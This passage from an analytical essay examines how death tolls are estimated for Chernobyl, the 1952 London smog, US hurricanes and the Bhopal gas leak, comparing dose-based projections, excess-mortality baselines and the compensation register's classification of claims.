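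Even the lowest of these totals, 4,000, is 80 times a threshold of 50 deaths. Whether a law with that threshold applied would therefore not depend on where the total falls between 4,000 and 60,000. But the law would have to specify whether statistical deaths count, because the number of identified deaths is so close to 50.

### Why nobody can find the missing deaths

Even if Chernobyl's radiation is killing thousands of people, their deaths are hard to find in cancer statistics. Among the most exposed, the main obstacle is that researchers don't know exactly how many cancer deaths to expect without the radiation. About a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, so among 600,000 people, about 150,000 would be expected to die of it. Chance can move that number by about 770 either way, which is too little to account for an extra 4,000 deaths.

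The projected extra deaths amount to 2.7 percent of the cancer deaths expected without the accident, so a 3 percent error in the expected number is enough to hide them. The Chernobyl Forum itself used two different baselines. Its press release puts the cancer deaths expected without the accident at a quarter of the group, or about 150,000, but the report behind it, which Gronlund quotes, gives approximately 100,000. The difference of 50,000 is more than twelve times the projected number of extra deaths.

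Real populations also change in ways that have a larger effect than 3 percent. Smoking and drinking habits shifted as the Soviet Union broke up. Doctors examined clean-up workers every year and found small tumours that they would have missed in other people. Deaths from causes other than cancer also rose among adults in Belarus and Ukraine, which is why Cardis and colleagues doubt that radiation explains the rise in cancer deaths there. People also move away. *Cancers after Chornobyl*, a Ukrainian study, had data on fewer than half of its original group by 2016, although many of the others will have died.

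Across Europe, the 16,000 projected deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. If one in five of the 570 million people dies of cancer, the expected total is 114 million, and chance alone could move it by about 21,000 either way.

Researchers can try to get around the baseline problem by comparing places with more and less fallout, but this can also mislead. One Swedish study attributed 1,278 cancer cases between 1988 and 1999 to the fallout. That was surprisingly many, since the linear no-threshold model gives only about 300 cancer deaths in Sweden over 50 years, against a million from other causes. Later, *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden before and after the Chernobyl nuclear power* applied the 1986 fallout map to cancers from 1980 to 1985, before the accident. Men in the county that would receive the most fallout already had 10 percent more cancer than men in the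 counties that would receive the least. From 1986 to 2009 the difference was 9 percent, so researchers who looked only at the later period might have attributed an existing gap to Chernobyl. Among women the gap widened from 3 to 8 percent, but cancer did not rise steadily with fallout, and the researchers could not distinguish any effect of the accident.

### The dispute over very small doses

Multiplying a collective dose by a single risk factor only works if risk is proportional to dose. The linear no-threshold model assumes that it is, down to the smallest dose. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert, someone who received the European average of 0.3 millisieverts has a 15 in a million chance of dying from it. Across 500 million people, that comes to 7,500 deaths. If radiation is harmless below some threshold, and all of those people received less than that, the number is zero.

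The projected death toll depends heavily on whether very low doses cause harm. About 227,000 of Gronlund's 465,000 person-sieverts went to people outside the three republics, most of whom received much less radiation from Chernobyl than they get from natural sources in a year. If those doses did no harm, her estimate of 27,000 deaths falls by about 13,000. The published uncertainty ranges do not cover this possibility. Cardis and colleagues say that the unknown effect of very low doses adds uncertainty beyond their interval, so their lower limit of 6,700 holds only if the model is roughly right.

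It is very hard to test the model directly. The World, a US public radio programme that interviewed Gronlund in 2011, cites an estimate by the National Academies that a dose of 100 millisieverts to each of 100 people would cause one extra cancer. About 42 of them would develop cancer anyway. For the extra cancers to exceed the usual variation due to chance, a study needs at least this many people:

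N = 4b / (kd)²

Here b is the ordinary chance of cancer (0.42), k is the extra risk per sievert (0.1) and d is the dose in sieverts. At 100 millisieverts, N is about 17,000 people followed for life. Because the formula squares the dose, a dose a hundred times smaller requires ten thousand times as many people, so N is about 170 million at 1 millisievert. Both figures assume that researchers know the ordinary cancer rate perfectly.

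The case for the model rests on evidence from higher doses and from biology. Among female bomb survivors, the relationship between dose and the risk of solid cancer is consistent with a straight line. Leukaemia does not follow one, and projections usually treat it separately. Nuclear workers are a better comparison for Chernobyl, since they receive their doses slowly. According to *Cancers after Chornobyl*, a study of 308,297 of them in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancer rose by 47 percent per gray, with a 90 percent range of 18 to 79 percent. For the Chernobyl Forum's most exposed group, at 66 millisieverts, that rate gives an increase of about 3 percent, which is what the Forum projected. The projection for that group therefore doesn't depend on the bomb survivors alone.

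BEIR VII concluded that the risk is proportional to dose, with no threshold below which it disappears, and regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency use this model. Opponents include the American Nuclear Society, which considers the evidence too weak for projecting the effects of low doses. One of The World's listeners objected that no other poison works this way. A few scientists even claim that small doses are beneficial, but Gale writes that few data support this.

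The model might also underestimate the risk. Green points out that BEIR VII found the data compatible with anything from a reduced risk at low doses to twice the risk that radiation standards assume. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* cites an analysis of bomb survivors in which low doses may have been more dangerous per unit than high ones. It also reports that radiation can make cells genetically unstable and can affect neighbouring cells that it did not hit, two effects that the standard theory did not include. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* considers estimates of the dose from swallowed or inhaled material uncertain by a factor of ten or more for some radioactive substances.

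In response, UNSCEAR refused to project deaths in populations exposed to low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties". It added that such projections are extremely hard to communicate honestly to officials and the public. It does not reject the linear no-threshold model for radiation protection, where caution is deliberate. These positions are consistent because a safety limit can be useful even if it overstates the risk, whereas a death toll is supposed to be correct.

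Green replies that there is no other way to estimate the toll, and accuses the nuclear industry's defenders of treating uncertainty as if it were zero risk. UNSCEAR's position is also awkward because it was one of the UN bodies in the Chernobyl Forum, which published the 4,000. (Green goes too far when he writes that UNSCEAR itself made that estimate, and Gale makes the same mistake.)

UNSCEAR does not claim that the number is zero, and Green accepts that it is reasonable to call the toll unknowable. He objects to people who accept UNSCEAR's refusal to estimate it and then report a total of 50. This happens easily, because leaving the uncertain deaths out of a total has the same effect as counting them as zero. Even a sceptic who thinks it equally likely that the model is right and that tiny doses are harmless should expect half of the 13,000 deaths projected outside the three republics,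 or about 6,500, rather than zero. It would probably be more informative to publish the projection in two parts, one for people with substantial doses and one for everyone else, and to say that the second part may be zero.

In August 1986, Robert Gale told reporters that experts expected between 1,000 and 75,000 deaths worldwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Could Cause 75,000 Deaths Worldwide, Expert Says*. In 2026 he called such predictions "fundamentally unverifiable", though he also wrote that most scientists accept the linear no-threshold model and that failing to detect extra cancers does not prove there were none.

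He is right about the totals, since no study could confirm 16,000 deaths among 114 million. But researchers can test parts of the calculation where doses were high. In 1996 they projected that leukaemia might rise detectably among clean-up workers with relatively high doses. *Cancers after Chornobyl* describes a later study of 110,645 Ukrainian workers, which found that the risk did rise with dose and attributed 16 percent of the 137 leukaemia cases analysed, or about 22, to radiation. The result only partly confirms the projection. The estimated increase in risk of 126 percent per gray has a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 358 percent, and more than half of the cases collected were a type of leukaemia that earlier studies of bomb survivors had not linked to radiation. The same kind of test is impossible for Europeans outside the three republics. By the formula above, their average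 dose of 0.3 millisieverts would require a study of about 1.9 billion people, several times the population of Europe.

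## Deaths estimated from excess mortality

Researchers estimate excess mortality by comparing the number of deaths with a baseline, the number expected without the disaster. Unlike the Chernobyl projections, which calculate deaths from radiation doses, this method doesn't require knowing anyone's dose or how the disaster kills, so researchers can use it when nobody measured the exposure. The difficult part is estimating the baseline.

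### The baseline and the end date

In an early example, Paris doctors certified only 213 deaths from influenza in December 1889 and January 1890, but *Indirect Mortality from Influenza* (1890) reports that deaths from all causes were 5,500 above average. Jacques Bertillon, who ran the city's statistical department, thought the epidemic explained the difference. Many patients had seen a doctor only after they developed pneumonia or bronchitis, so their death certificates did not mention influenza. He believed influenza had also hastened deaths from heart disease, diabetes and other chronic illnesses.

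Bertillon couldn't tell from the total of 5,500 what had caused the extra deaths, so he had to rule out other explanations separately. He pointed out that other infectious diseases were no more common than usual and that the winter was, if anything, mild.

Comparing deaths with the wrong baseline can show an excess even when there was no disaster. *The Excess Winter Deaths Measure* found that deaths in London from 1997 to 2012 were 19 percent higher from December to March than in other months. Excluding deaths attributed to temperature reduced the difference to 7 percent. A team that compared deaths during a December disaster with the yearly average would therefore count many ordinary winter deaths as disaster deaths.

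Excess mortality estimates also depend on changes in population. If people leave after a hurricane, fewer deaths should be expected among those who stay, so a team that ignores the departures will underestimate the excess. Econbrowser's *How Not to Estimate Losses from Climatic Disasters* plots competing estimates for Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. Only some of the models adjust for population.

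A later end date can raise or lower the total. Suppose a heatwave kills 100 people in a week, and 60 of them were so ill that they would have died within two months. The excess is 100 after a week but only 40 after two months, because 60 fewer people than expected die in the weeks after the heatwave. If the heatwave also damaged other people's health, their later deaths could make the total rise again.

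### The London smog of 1952

In December 1952 a thick smog settled over London and deaths rose sharply. In a 1954 report, the Ministry of Health attributed about 4,000 deaths to the smog, counting none after 20 December. But death rates remained above the previous year's, by about 80 percent in December, 50 percent in January and 40 percent in February. In *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*, Bell and Davis (2001) included deaths until the end of February and estimated a toll of about 12,000.

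Almost all of the difference comes from the end date. Between 21 December and 28 February, 8,275 more people died in Greater London than in the same period a year earlier. Adding these deaths to the ministry's 4,000 gives 12,275.

The ministry blamed influenza for the later deaths, although it recognised that the smog might have caused some of them. Influenza broke out in early 1953, but there had been no epidemic the winter before. If the earlier winter is the baseline, influenza deaths in 1953 count as excess deaths whether or not the smog contributed to them.

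Researchers later estimated the influenza deaths separately, using records from a London general practice with about 6,000 patients. Six percent of the patients had influenza in 1953, and the records suggested that it killed 0.2 percent of those who caught it. Greater London had about 8.6 million people, so the calculation is:

8.6 million × 0.06 × 0.002 ≈ 1,030 deaths

Other infection rates, including one from unvaccinated volunteers in a vaccine trial, gave estimates of up to about 1,400 deaths. To account for all 8,275 deaths, influenza would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice as large a share of those infected.

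This is a good argument that influenza doesn't explain all the deaths, but the estimate of 1,030 influenza deaths is uncertain. Six percent of the practice's 6,000 patients is 360 people, and at a fatality rate of 0.2 percent, fewer than one of them would be expected to die. The practice was too small for its records to show how deadly influenza was that winter. The Paris figures also suggest that influenza can kill far more people than doctors notice. If the fatality rate in London was three times as high, influenza would account for about 3,100 of the deaths.

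| Counted until | Deaths attributed to influenza | Deaths left for the smog |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December | None | 4,000 |
| 28 February | 5,655 | 6,600 |
| 28 February | 3,100 | 9,200 |
| 28 February | 1,000–1,400 | 10,900–11,300 |
| 28 February | None | 12,300 |

The ministry counted 5,655 influenza deaths nationwide in the first three months of 1953. That number is almost certainly too high for London, but subtracting all of it still leaves about 2,600 later deaths unexplained, so the smog probably killed well over 4,000 people. The figure of 12,000 is close to the maximum for these dates because it attributes none of the excess deaths to influenza.

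Even if polluted air killed most of these people, they may have died from pollution after the early December smog. Pollution stayed above normal through January, and weekly deaths followed pollution levels even when researchers left out the week of the smog. Some people may also have died of influenza because the smog had damaged their lungs. If so, both the smog and influenza caused those deaths, and subtracting all influenza deaths makes the smog's toll too low.

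### Fourteen years of deaths after a hurricane

The London dispute is about deaths over a three-month period. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (Young and Hsiang, 2024) follows death rates for 20 years after each of 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that reached the coast of the mainland United States between 1930 and 2015. The paper estimates an average of 7,170 to 11,430 deaths per storm, compared with 24 in official statistics.

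They compared each state with itself at other times. They reconstructed each storm's wind speeds, averaged them by state and month, and related the averages to monthly death rates from 1950 to 2015. They used deconvolution because storms often strike a state before the effects of earlier ones have faded. This technique estimates a single curve of extra deaths over time that, when added up for all the storms a state has had, best fits the state's death rates. The model also adjusts for each state's usual death rate, seasons and long-term trends, for temperature, and for national events such as influenza outbreaks.

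The curve rises for almost six years after a storm and returns to zero after 172 months, or a little over 14 years. By then, an average hit on a state has caused about 37 extra deaths per 100,000 residents. About 0.6 percent of the extra deaths, or roughly 44 to 70 per storm, occur in the month of landfall. That is not far from the official toll of 24, so nearly all of the gap between the two tolls comes from counting deaths for longer. The next table applies the published curve to shorter windows.

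| Counted for | Share of the eventual total | Deaths per average storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 430–680 |
| 5 years | 39% | 2,800–4,500 |
| 10 years | 83% | 5,900–9,500 |
| 172 months | 100% | 7,170–11,430 |

The running total of excess deaths is highest when the excess falls to zero, so stopping there gives the largest possible figure. If deaths later fell below normal because some people who would have died then had already died, a longer count would give a smaller figure.

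Researchers who count deaths for only two months get far lower totals. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* covers the month of each storm and the month after, in 1,258 counties from 1988 to 2019. It estimates about 18,700 excess deaths over those 32 years in the counties and years with clear evidence of an excess, while Young and Hsiang estimate 55,280 to 88,080 deaths every year.

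Young and Hsiang tested whether their model would attribute deaths to storms that had not caused them. They shuffled the storms among months and states in four ways, 1,000 times each, and ran the model on each shuffled record. These records showed no effect on average, and few produced an estimate as large as the estimate from the real record.

The results are still hard to believe, and Young and Hsiang write that they first suspected an error in their calculations. If the estimates are right, storms account for 3.2 to 5.1 percent of all deaths in the mainland United States, 13 percent of deaths in Florida and a quarter of all infant deaths. Ninety-nine percent of the extra infant deaths came more than 21 months after the storm, so those babies had not been conceived when it struck. Any effect on them must have come through lasting changes to their families or surroundings.

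The study does not establish what those changes were. Young and Hsiang suggest that families may spend their savings on repairs and have less left for health care, that relatives may move away, or that local governments may cut health budgets. Stress and changes to the natural environment are other possible causes. Death certificates don't help much, because they almost never mention the storm. About 59 percent of the extra deaths are classified as "other", which includes diabetes, suicide and sudden infant death.

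The paper's referees disagreed about how far to trust it. One objected in the published *Peer Review File* that storms do not strike at random, since June in Texas is not comparable to August in North Carolina. The model's adjustments for state and season answer part of that objection. The same referee also worried about averaging wind over whole states, because coastal and inland populations differ. Young and Hsiang replied that this would bias the result only if stronger storms systematically hit the more populated or vulnerable parts of a state. The referee still thought their assumption that this does not happen would probably fail.

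Another referee, asked to check the meteorology, pointed out that wind caused only 8 percent of direct deaths in US hurricanes from 1963 to 2012. Water caused most of the rest, and wind speed is only a rough guide to rainfall. But a poor measure of a storm's strength usually obscures a real effect rather than creating a false one, so this objection casts more doubt on the exact number than on whether there is an effect. A third referee thought the estimate might be too low, because people who leave the state after a storm are no longer counted.

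The published range also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers differences between versions of the model but not uncertainty due to chance. The main result, 5.37 extra deaths per 100,000 people for each metre per second of wind, has a 95 percent range of about 1.8 to 9.0. At the bottom of that range, the lower estimate of 7,170 deaths per storm would fall to about 2,400, which is still a hundred times the official count.

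The study also cannot provide the toll of any particular hurricane. On average, a storm adds about 13 deaths a month to a state's total. In a state where 4,000 people normally die each month, an error of a third of one percent in the baseline could hide that effect or make one appear where there was none. Young and Hsiang could estimate the effect only by averaging over thousands of cases in which a storm hit a state, which is impossible for a disaster that has happened once.

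### The estimate of 985,000 deaths from Chernobyl

The highest well-known death toll for Chernobyl is an excess-mortality estimate. In *Chernobyl: Consequences of the Catastrophe for People and the Environment*, Alexey Yablokov, Vassily Nesterenko and Alexey Nesterenko (2009) estimated that the disaster caused 985,000 deaths up to 2004. They compared death rates in more and less contaminated places because they distrusted calculations based on radiation dose. The Soviet authorities had kept data secret, and few people's doses had been measured.

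Their main comparison comes from a Russian study of six provinces with considerable fallout and six neighbouring provinces with less. Each group had between 7 and 8 million people. After adjusting for age, the study found 60,400 extra deaths in the contaminated provinces between 1990 and 2004. Yablokov and colleagues treated these as 3.75 percent of the people living on contaminated land and applied that percentage to Belarus and Ukraine as well:

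5.65 million people × 0.0375 ≈ 212,000 deaths

(They also give the Russian rate as 34 per 1,000, which would make the total about 192,000.) The 212,000 is about a fifth of the 985,000. Mikhail Balonov points out that most of the remaining deaths would have to be elsewhere in Europe or even further away, in a review that the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights reposted as *Devastating review of Yablokov's Chernobyl*. Balonov was the Chernobyl Forum's scientific secretary, and the book was partly an attack on the Forum's report, so he was not a neutral reviewer.

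His main objection is to the baseline. After the Soviet Union broke up, health care deteriorated and death rates rose across the region for reasons unrelated to radiation. IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Chernobyl Fatalities?* raises the same problem, although its writer had not yet seen the book. Comparing neighbouring provinces partly answers this objection, since the crisis affected all of them, but the comparison works only if it raised death rates equally in both groups.

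A small difference in death rates would be enough to produce the whole estimate of 60,400 deaths. At 2002 rates, roughly two million people would have died in the six contaminated provinces over 15 years, and 60,400 is about 3 percent of that. Age-adjusted death rates in those provinces varied by more than 3 percent in 2002, from 17.7 per 1,000 in Kaluga to 19.6 in Tula. Bryansk had the heaviest fallout in Russia but the second-lowest rate of the six, 18.0. If radiation were the main reason for the excess, Bryansk's rate should be among the highest. The published margin of error, 54,880 to 65,920 deaths, does not allow for ordinary differences of this size between provinces.

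The book also treats Lipetsk inconsistently. Lipetsk province is one of the six less contaminated provinces whose death rates the calculation uses to estimate what would have happened without heavy fallout. But elsewhere the book lists a 67 percent rise in deaths in Lipetsk city between 1986 and 1995 as evidence of harm from Chernobyl. Yablokov and colleagues argue that health trends in Lipetsk and Belgorod do not match the official fallout data, and that their estimate may therefore be too low. That is possible if the data are wrong, but deaths would also rise in places with little fallout if the crisis of the 1990s was the cause.

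The evidence from Belarus has a similar weakness. Between 1985 and 2001, age-adjusted death rates rose by 37 to 43 percent in two less contaminated provinces and by 60 percent in heavily contaminated Gomel. The book attributes the difference to radiation on the grounds that the provinces were otherwise alike. But contamination also led to fear, resettlement and restrictions on farming, which can damage health without radiation exposure. Deaths from those causes might belong in the disaster's toll, but they would not be radiation deaths.

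Mona Dreicer (2010), a specialist in nuclear risk, reviewed the book and found that it consistently left out research reporting little or no harm, used inconsistent scientific units, and gave readers too little background to judge the data. She thought it could still guide researchers to studies in Slavic languages that they might otherwise miss. Balonov was harsher about those sources, many of which were conference papers, thesis abstracts and websites that outsiders could hardly check.

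Defenders consider the neglect of those studies a reason to take the book seriously. The New York Academy of Sciences, which published it, said that earlier estimates had "largely downplayed or ignored" findings from Eastern Europe, according to IEEE Spectrum. The Academy also printed a notice that the views in its publications were the authors' own. In 2021 the campaign group Beyond Nuclear was still repeating the figure, in *Yablokov warned that a million or more have died from Chernobyl*, and added that many more people would have died since 2004. Neither statement addresses the objection about the baseline. The book itself acknowledges this problem for infants, saying that nobody can determine the exact number of added deaths because the trend without Chernobyl is unknown.

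Both sides can misuse the clean-up workers' death rates. The book reports that 112,000 to 125,000 of the workers, about 15 percent, had died by 2005. Balonov objects that some would have died anyway, and that Russian workers had lower death rates than other Russians of the same age and sex. But the workers were mostly healthy young adults when recruited, as the book points out, so they should have had lower death rates than average. Their low rates make mass deaths unlikely but don't rule out a smaller effect.

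Balonov's argument that a million deaths would not have gone unnoticed is also less convincing than it sounds. If about 1 percent of Europe's 570 million people die each year, more than 100 million died between the accident and the end of 2004. The estimate places 773,000 extra deaths outside the contaminated territories, which is less than 1 percent of that total and could easily be hidden by other changes in the number of deaths.

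The doses are a better reason to reject the figure. If a worldwide collective dose of 465,000 to 600,000 person-sieverts killed 985,000 people, each person-sievert would have to cause about two deaths, while most projections assume 0.05 to 0.1. In the book's foreword, the Ukrainian biologist Dimitro Grodzinsky argues that official doses are too low because they don't account for short-lived radioactive substances and contaminated forest foods such as mushrooms. But even at 0.1 deaths per person-sievert, the true collective dose would have to be about 16 times the 600,000 estimate to explain 985,000 deaths.

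## Deaths recognised through claims and certificates

An excess-mortality estimate doesn't identify who died, so to compensate the families, a government has to open a register, invite them to apply and decide each case. The accepted cases then become the official death toll, even though the number depends on who may apply, what evidence they have, how officials classify each death and when the register closes. At Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide factory killed thousands of people, tolls of about 5,000 and about 15,000 both come from the same register.

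### The first counts at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate leaked from a factory run by Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The gas drifted over crowded districts nearby. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*, the symptoms of poisoning worsen over one to three days and can end in lung injury and cardiac arrest.

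Supreme Court Observer and Muralidhar's *Unsettling Truths, Untold Tales* (2004), a history of the litigation, both put first-day deaths at Bhopal at around 3,828. Officials probably didn't arrive at that figure until years later, although it looks like a body count. In April 1988, a court order still gave the Indian government's figure for all deaths as 2,660. Rediff's *Did Bhopal tragedy claim 22,917 lives?* (2011) cites a lower figure, 2,500 deaths by 1985, from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body.

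Other estimates for the first days are much higher. Chemistry World cites an Amnesty International estimate of 7,000 to 10,000. *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, published on a campaign website, describes an estimate based on the number of shrouds needed for Hindu funerals, with additions for Muslim burials and unrecorded deaths. The additions are guesses, so the estimate is rough. But the method is meant to fill a gap in the official counts, which left out people who fled the city that night and died elsewhere.

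A 1985 law gave the Indian government the exclusive right to represent the victims. The government sued Union Carbide for about $3.3 billion and settled for $470 million in February 1989, with the Supreme Court's approval. The court assumed about 3,000 deaths. According to the Supreme Court of India's ruling on the settlement in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), the 1989 judges wanted immediate relief for the victims and considered a broad estimate good enough. They also promised to review the settlement if there turned out to be so many deaths and disabilities that its basic assumptions no longer held.

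Nobody had yet examined the claims behind the 3,000. Tribunals began deciding them in November 1992, according to the Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster*.

### What a family had to prove

A dead person could be added to the official list only if someone filed a claim, and when a whole family had died, there was often nobody left to file one. A deputy commissioner put each claim in a category, such as death, permanent disability or minor injury, and set the compensation. Muralidhar counts 21 stages in the handling of each file. The government treated 36 of the city's wards as severely affected, and a 1994 directive required people from 20 other wards to prove an actual injury before the tribunals would consider their claims.

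Many families lacked the necessary documents. *Many relief claims rejected* (Down To Earth, January 1993) reported that the tribunals were rejecting more than half of the death claims for lack of evidence. Two years later the Supreme Court ordered an interim payment of 25,000 rupees for undecided death claims if the family had a basic identification document. In July 1995, 1,653 death claims were undecided. The commissioner in charge reported that his office had been able to make only three interim payments and that only eight pending cases qualified. Most of the other families presumably had no document that the office would accept.

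Medical evidence was just as scarce. The Wire's *Why Victims of the 1984 Bhopal Gas Tragedy Are Yet to Find Closure* (2023), by the campaigner N.D. Jayaprakash, says that most people who went to hospital after the leak never received a copy of their records. The official medical examinations began in January 1987, so they could not provide evidence about anyone who had died before then. They were often superficial even for the living. Satinath Sarangi, who works at a clinic for survivors, reports that doctors gave the three main tests to less than 8 percent of the claimants they examined (Sarangi, in *Compensation to Bhopal gas victims*).

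In a survey of 3,881 people that Muralidhar describes, about 70 percent said the judge had spent ten minutes or less on their case, and more than four in five had no legal aid. Most of them had claimed for injuries. Death claims are harder to judge because the tribunal also has to decide what killed the person. Victims' groups complained that the judges had no proper medical guidelines, let alone anything like the probability of causation that researchers can calculate for thyroid cancer.

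In 1996 the groups told the Supreme Court that the tribunals had rejected over 28 percent of death claims and treated over 36 percent as injury claims. They blamed missing death certificates, ignorant officials, a lack of guidelines and families' inability to pay large enough bribes. The claims office denied any injustice. But a committee of three lawyers sent to Bhopal by the Supreme Court had already concluded that converting death claims into injury claims was improper and that officials were changing categories without a proper medical evaluation. Bribery was probably a smaller problem than missing documents, since only 9 percent of survey respondents said they had been made to pay bribes.

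### How 10,047 deaths became injuries

By the end of May 2003 the register contained 22,149 death claims. The tribunals had decided all but 44 of them and awarded compensation in 15,190, according to Lok Sabha's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2003), a minister's written answer to the lower house of India's parliament. Muralidhar reads this as about 15,000 recognised deaths and concludes that the 1989 settlement had underestimated the deaths fivefold. But when the government asked the Supreme Court in December 2010 to make Union Carbide pay more, it claimed only 5,295 deaths.

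Another ministerial answer, Lok Sabha's *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Victims* (2010), explains the difference. The tribunals had paid for 5,295 deaths. In another 10,047 cases, the family had claimed for a death but the tribunal had accepted only an injury. These add up to 15,342, the number of deaths that Sarangi says the state government of Madhya Pradesh gave the Supreme Court in 2011. The two official tolls therefore come from the same files, but the higher one includes death claims that the tribunals paid as injuries.

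The figures also show which types of injury the 10,047 deaths were converted to. The answer to parliament lists injury awards separately from these cases. The government's petition four months later gives only one total for each type of injury. Together, these totals are 10,047 higher than the injury awards in the answer to parliament, so they must include the converted deaths.

| Category | Injury claims paid, August 2010 | Cases in the petition, December 2010 | Difference |
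|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disability | 3,199 | 4,902 | 1,703 |
| Temporary disability | 33,672 | 35,455 | 1,783 |
| Injury of utmost severity | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Minor injury | 521,333 | 527,894 | 6,561 |
| Total | 558,246 | 568,293 | 10,047 |

The government sought compensation for 6,561 dead people as cases of minor injury and for another 1,783 as cases of temporary disability.

This doesn't prove that the gas killed them, since someone could have had a mild injury in 1984 and died of something unrelated in 1990. But "minor injury" often meant only that a person had been there. Jayaprakash writes that most victims were put in this category because they could prove that they had lived in an affected area. A family that could prove residence but not the cause of death would probably have received the same classification. The 10,047 therefore probably include both people whom the gas killed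 and people whom it didn't, and the awards don't show how many there were of each.

On average, the tribunals paid families about 103,000 rupees for an accepted death and 34,000 for a death converted to an injury. They later doubled both amounts. In 2010 the government approved a further payment that brought the total for a recognised death to 1 million rupees. It approved nothing further for minor injuries, except for people with cancer or kidney failure.

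If families registered no more death claims after 2003, the tribunals accepted 24 percent of the 22,149 claims as deaths, paid for 45 percent as injuries and rejected 31 percent, or about 6,800.

Survivors' groups asked the government to change its figures, but a group of ministers decided in January 2012 that there was no need, according to Lok Sabha's *Compensation to Victims of Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2012). Sarangi says the minister from Madhya Pradesh accepted the decision, although his own government had used the figure of 15,342. Sarangi also points out that the national government had set aside money for pensions for 5,000 women widowed by the disaster. This is a good argument against a total of 5,295 deaths, because that total would mean that almost everyone who died was a married man.

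### When the register closed

People could register claims in two main periods. In the first, from 1985 to 1989, they filed about 600,000 claims of all kinds. By July 1995 the claims office had received 15,310 claims for deaths. In December 1996 the government invited new claims, including from the 20 wards outside the severely affected area. People filed more than 400,000, and death claims rose to 22,149.

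Reopening the register added about 6,800 death claims, a 45 percent increase. The minister told parliament in 2003 that death claims had risen because of the gas's delayed effects. That may explain some of the increase, but the second round also admitted people from other parts of the city and families who had missed the first round.

According to Sarangi and Chemistry World, the official count of about 15,000 covers deaths up to 1997. The number of accepted deaths still rose slightly, from 5,295 in December 2010 to 5,479 in October 2022, probably because the tribunals were still deciding old cases. In 2001, the Supreme Court gave people another chance to revive claims that officials had closed because the claimant missed a hearing, and 42,053 claims of all kinds returned to the tribunals. But if someone died in 2005 from lung damage caused by the gas, it was too late for their family to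 register the death.

To count such deaths, researchers have to study the exposed population rather than wait for claims. The ICMR did this from 1985 to 1994. According to Sarangi, it attributed 12,167 deaths by 1993 and about 3,500 additional miscarriages to the disaster. Subtracting its figure of 2,500 deaths by 1985 leaves about 9,700 deaths from 1986 to 1993, or roughly 1,200 a year. The ICMR also found that the number of people with symptoms had tripled seven years after the leak.

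The ICMR's total is at least plausible. About 500,000 people lived in the 36 severely affected wards. If 1 percent of them died in an ordinary year, that would be 5,000 deaths, and another 1,200 would raise the death rate by about a quarter. An increase that large is much easier to detect than the 2.7 percent increase in cancer deaths that the Chernobyl Forum projected. However, Sarangi does not explain how the ICMR separated deaths due to the gas from other deaths, so it is hard to judge the total's accuracy.

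Survivors' groups add later deaths. Their estimates include 22,872 deaths up to 2010, and Sarangi puts the total close to 25,000. He cites a state research centre that found at least one death a day due to the gas in 2000. If there was exactly one a day from 1994 to 2010, the total would be:

12,167 + 6,209 ≈ 18,400 deaths

The survivors' estimate of 22,872 would require about 1.7 deaths a day. The ICMR's figures imply 3.3 a day from 1986 to 1993. If the rate then fell steadily to one a day in 2000 and stayed there, the total would be about 21,300. The survivors' estimate is therefore somewhat high but not unreasonable, as long as the ICMR's figure is right. Most of the deaths in the estimate are statistical, unlike the 5,295, which are each recorded in a file under the person's name.

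| Figure | What it counts | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| 2,660 | Deaths reported by the Indian government | April 1988 |
| 3,000 | Deaths assumed in the settlement | 1989 |
| 5,295 | Claims accepted as deaths | Decided by December 2010 |
| 5,479 | Claims accepted as deaths | Decided by October 2022 |
| 12,167 | Deaths the ICMR attributed to the gas | 1993 |
| 15,342 | Death claims paid as deaths or injuries | Claims registered by 1997 |
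| 22,149 | All registered death claims | May 2003 |
| 22,872 | Survivors' estimate | 2010 |

The last two numbers are close by coincidence. The claims include deaths that the gas did not cause, and the survivors' estimate includes people whose families never filed a claim.

### Why the Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement

The government's 2010 request was a curative petition, the last way to challenge a Supreme Court judgment after the court has refused to review it. In March 2023 five judges dismissed it. They did not decide how many people had died, because they thought the settlement should stand even if the original figures were too low.

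The Supreme Court of India's main reason for refusing was that a settlement is either valid or, if there was fraud, void. The government had not alleged fraud. It wanted to keep the settlement and have Union Carbide pay more, and the judges knew of no legal principle that allowed this. They also criticised the government for waiting so long, when it had opposed earlier attempts by victims' groups to reopen the case. They feared that if they reopened it now, the company could demand evidence for every claimant.

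The judges also blamed the government for breaking a promise to insure future victims. In 1991 the Supreme Court had recognised that people without symptoms might become ill later, so it told the government to cover any shortage in the fund and to insure at least 100,000 people for eight years. The government never bought the insurance, which could have helped people who fell ill too late to file a claim. The judges called that "gross negligence" and said Union Carbide should not have to pay for it.

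The court found that the settlement had provided more than enough money for everything except minor injuries, using the government's own toll of 5,479 deaths. In 1989 it had allowed an average of 233,000 rupees per death. At that rate, the deaths cost about 580 million rupees more than the settlement assumed. The other categories, excluding minor injuries, cost 3.4 billion rupees less than assumed, mainly because the tribunals recognised about 5,000 permanent disabilities instead of the expected 30,000. That saving would cover a total of up to about 17,500 deaths, so the court's conclusion would still hold with the state's toll of 15,342, but not with the survivors' 22,872.

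This calculation assumes that the low number of permanent disabilities is correct, which survivors also dispute. Sarangi cites records from government hospitals in Bhopal that listed 502,686 people with chronic illnesses 18 years after the leak.

Leaders of survivors' organisations called the ruling a "judicial assault on the rights of victim survivors", according to The Leaflet. Jayaprakash had set out much of their case two months earlier. He argued that the settlement was meant for about 105,000 people but the government divided the money among more than 573,000, so each received on average less than a fifth of the intended amount. Union Carbide argued that about 500 million rupees were still unspent, and Jayaprakash replied that this money had been awarded to 11,652 people whom officials could no longer find.

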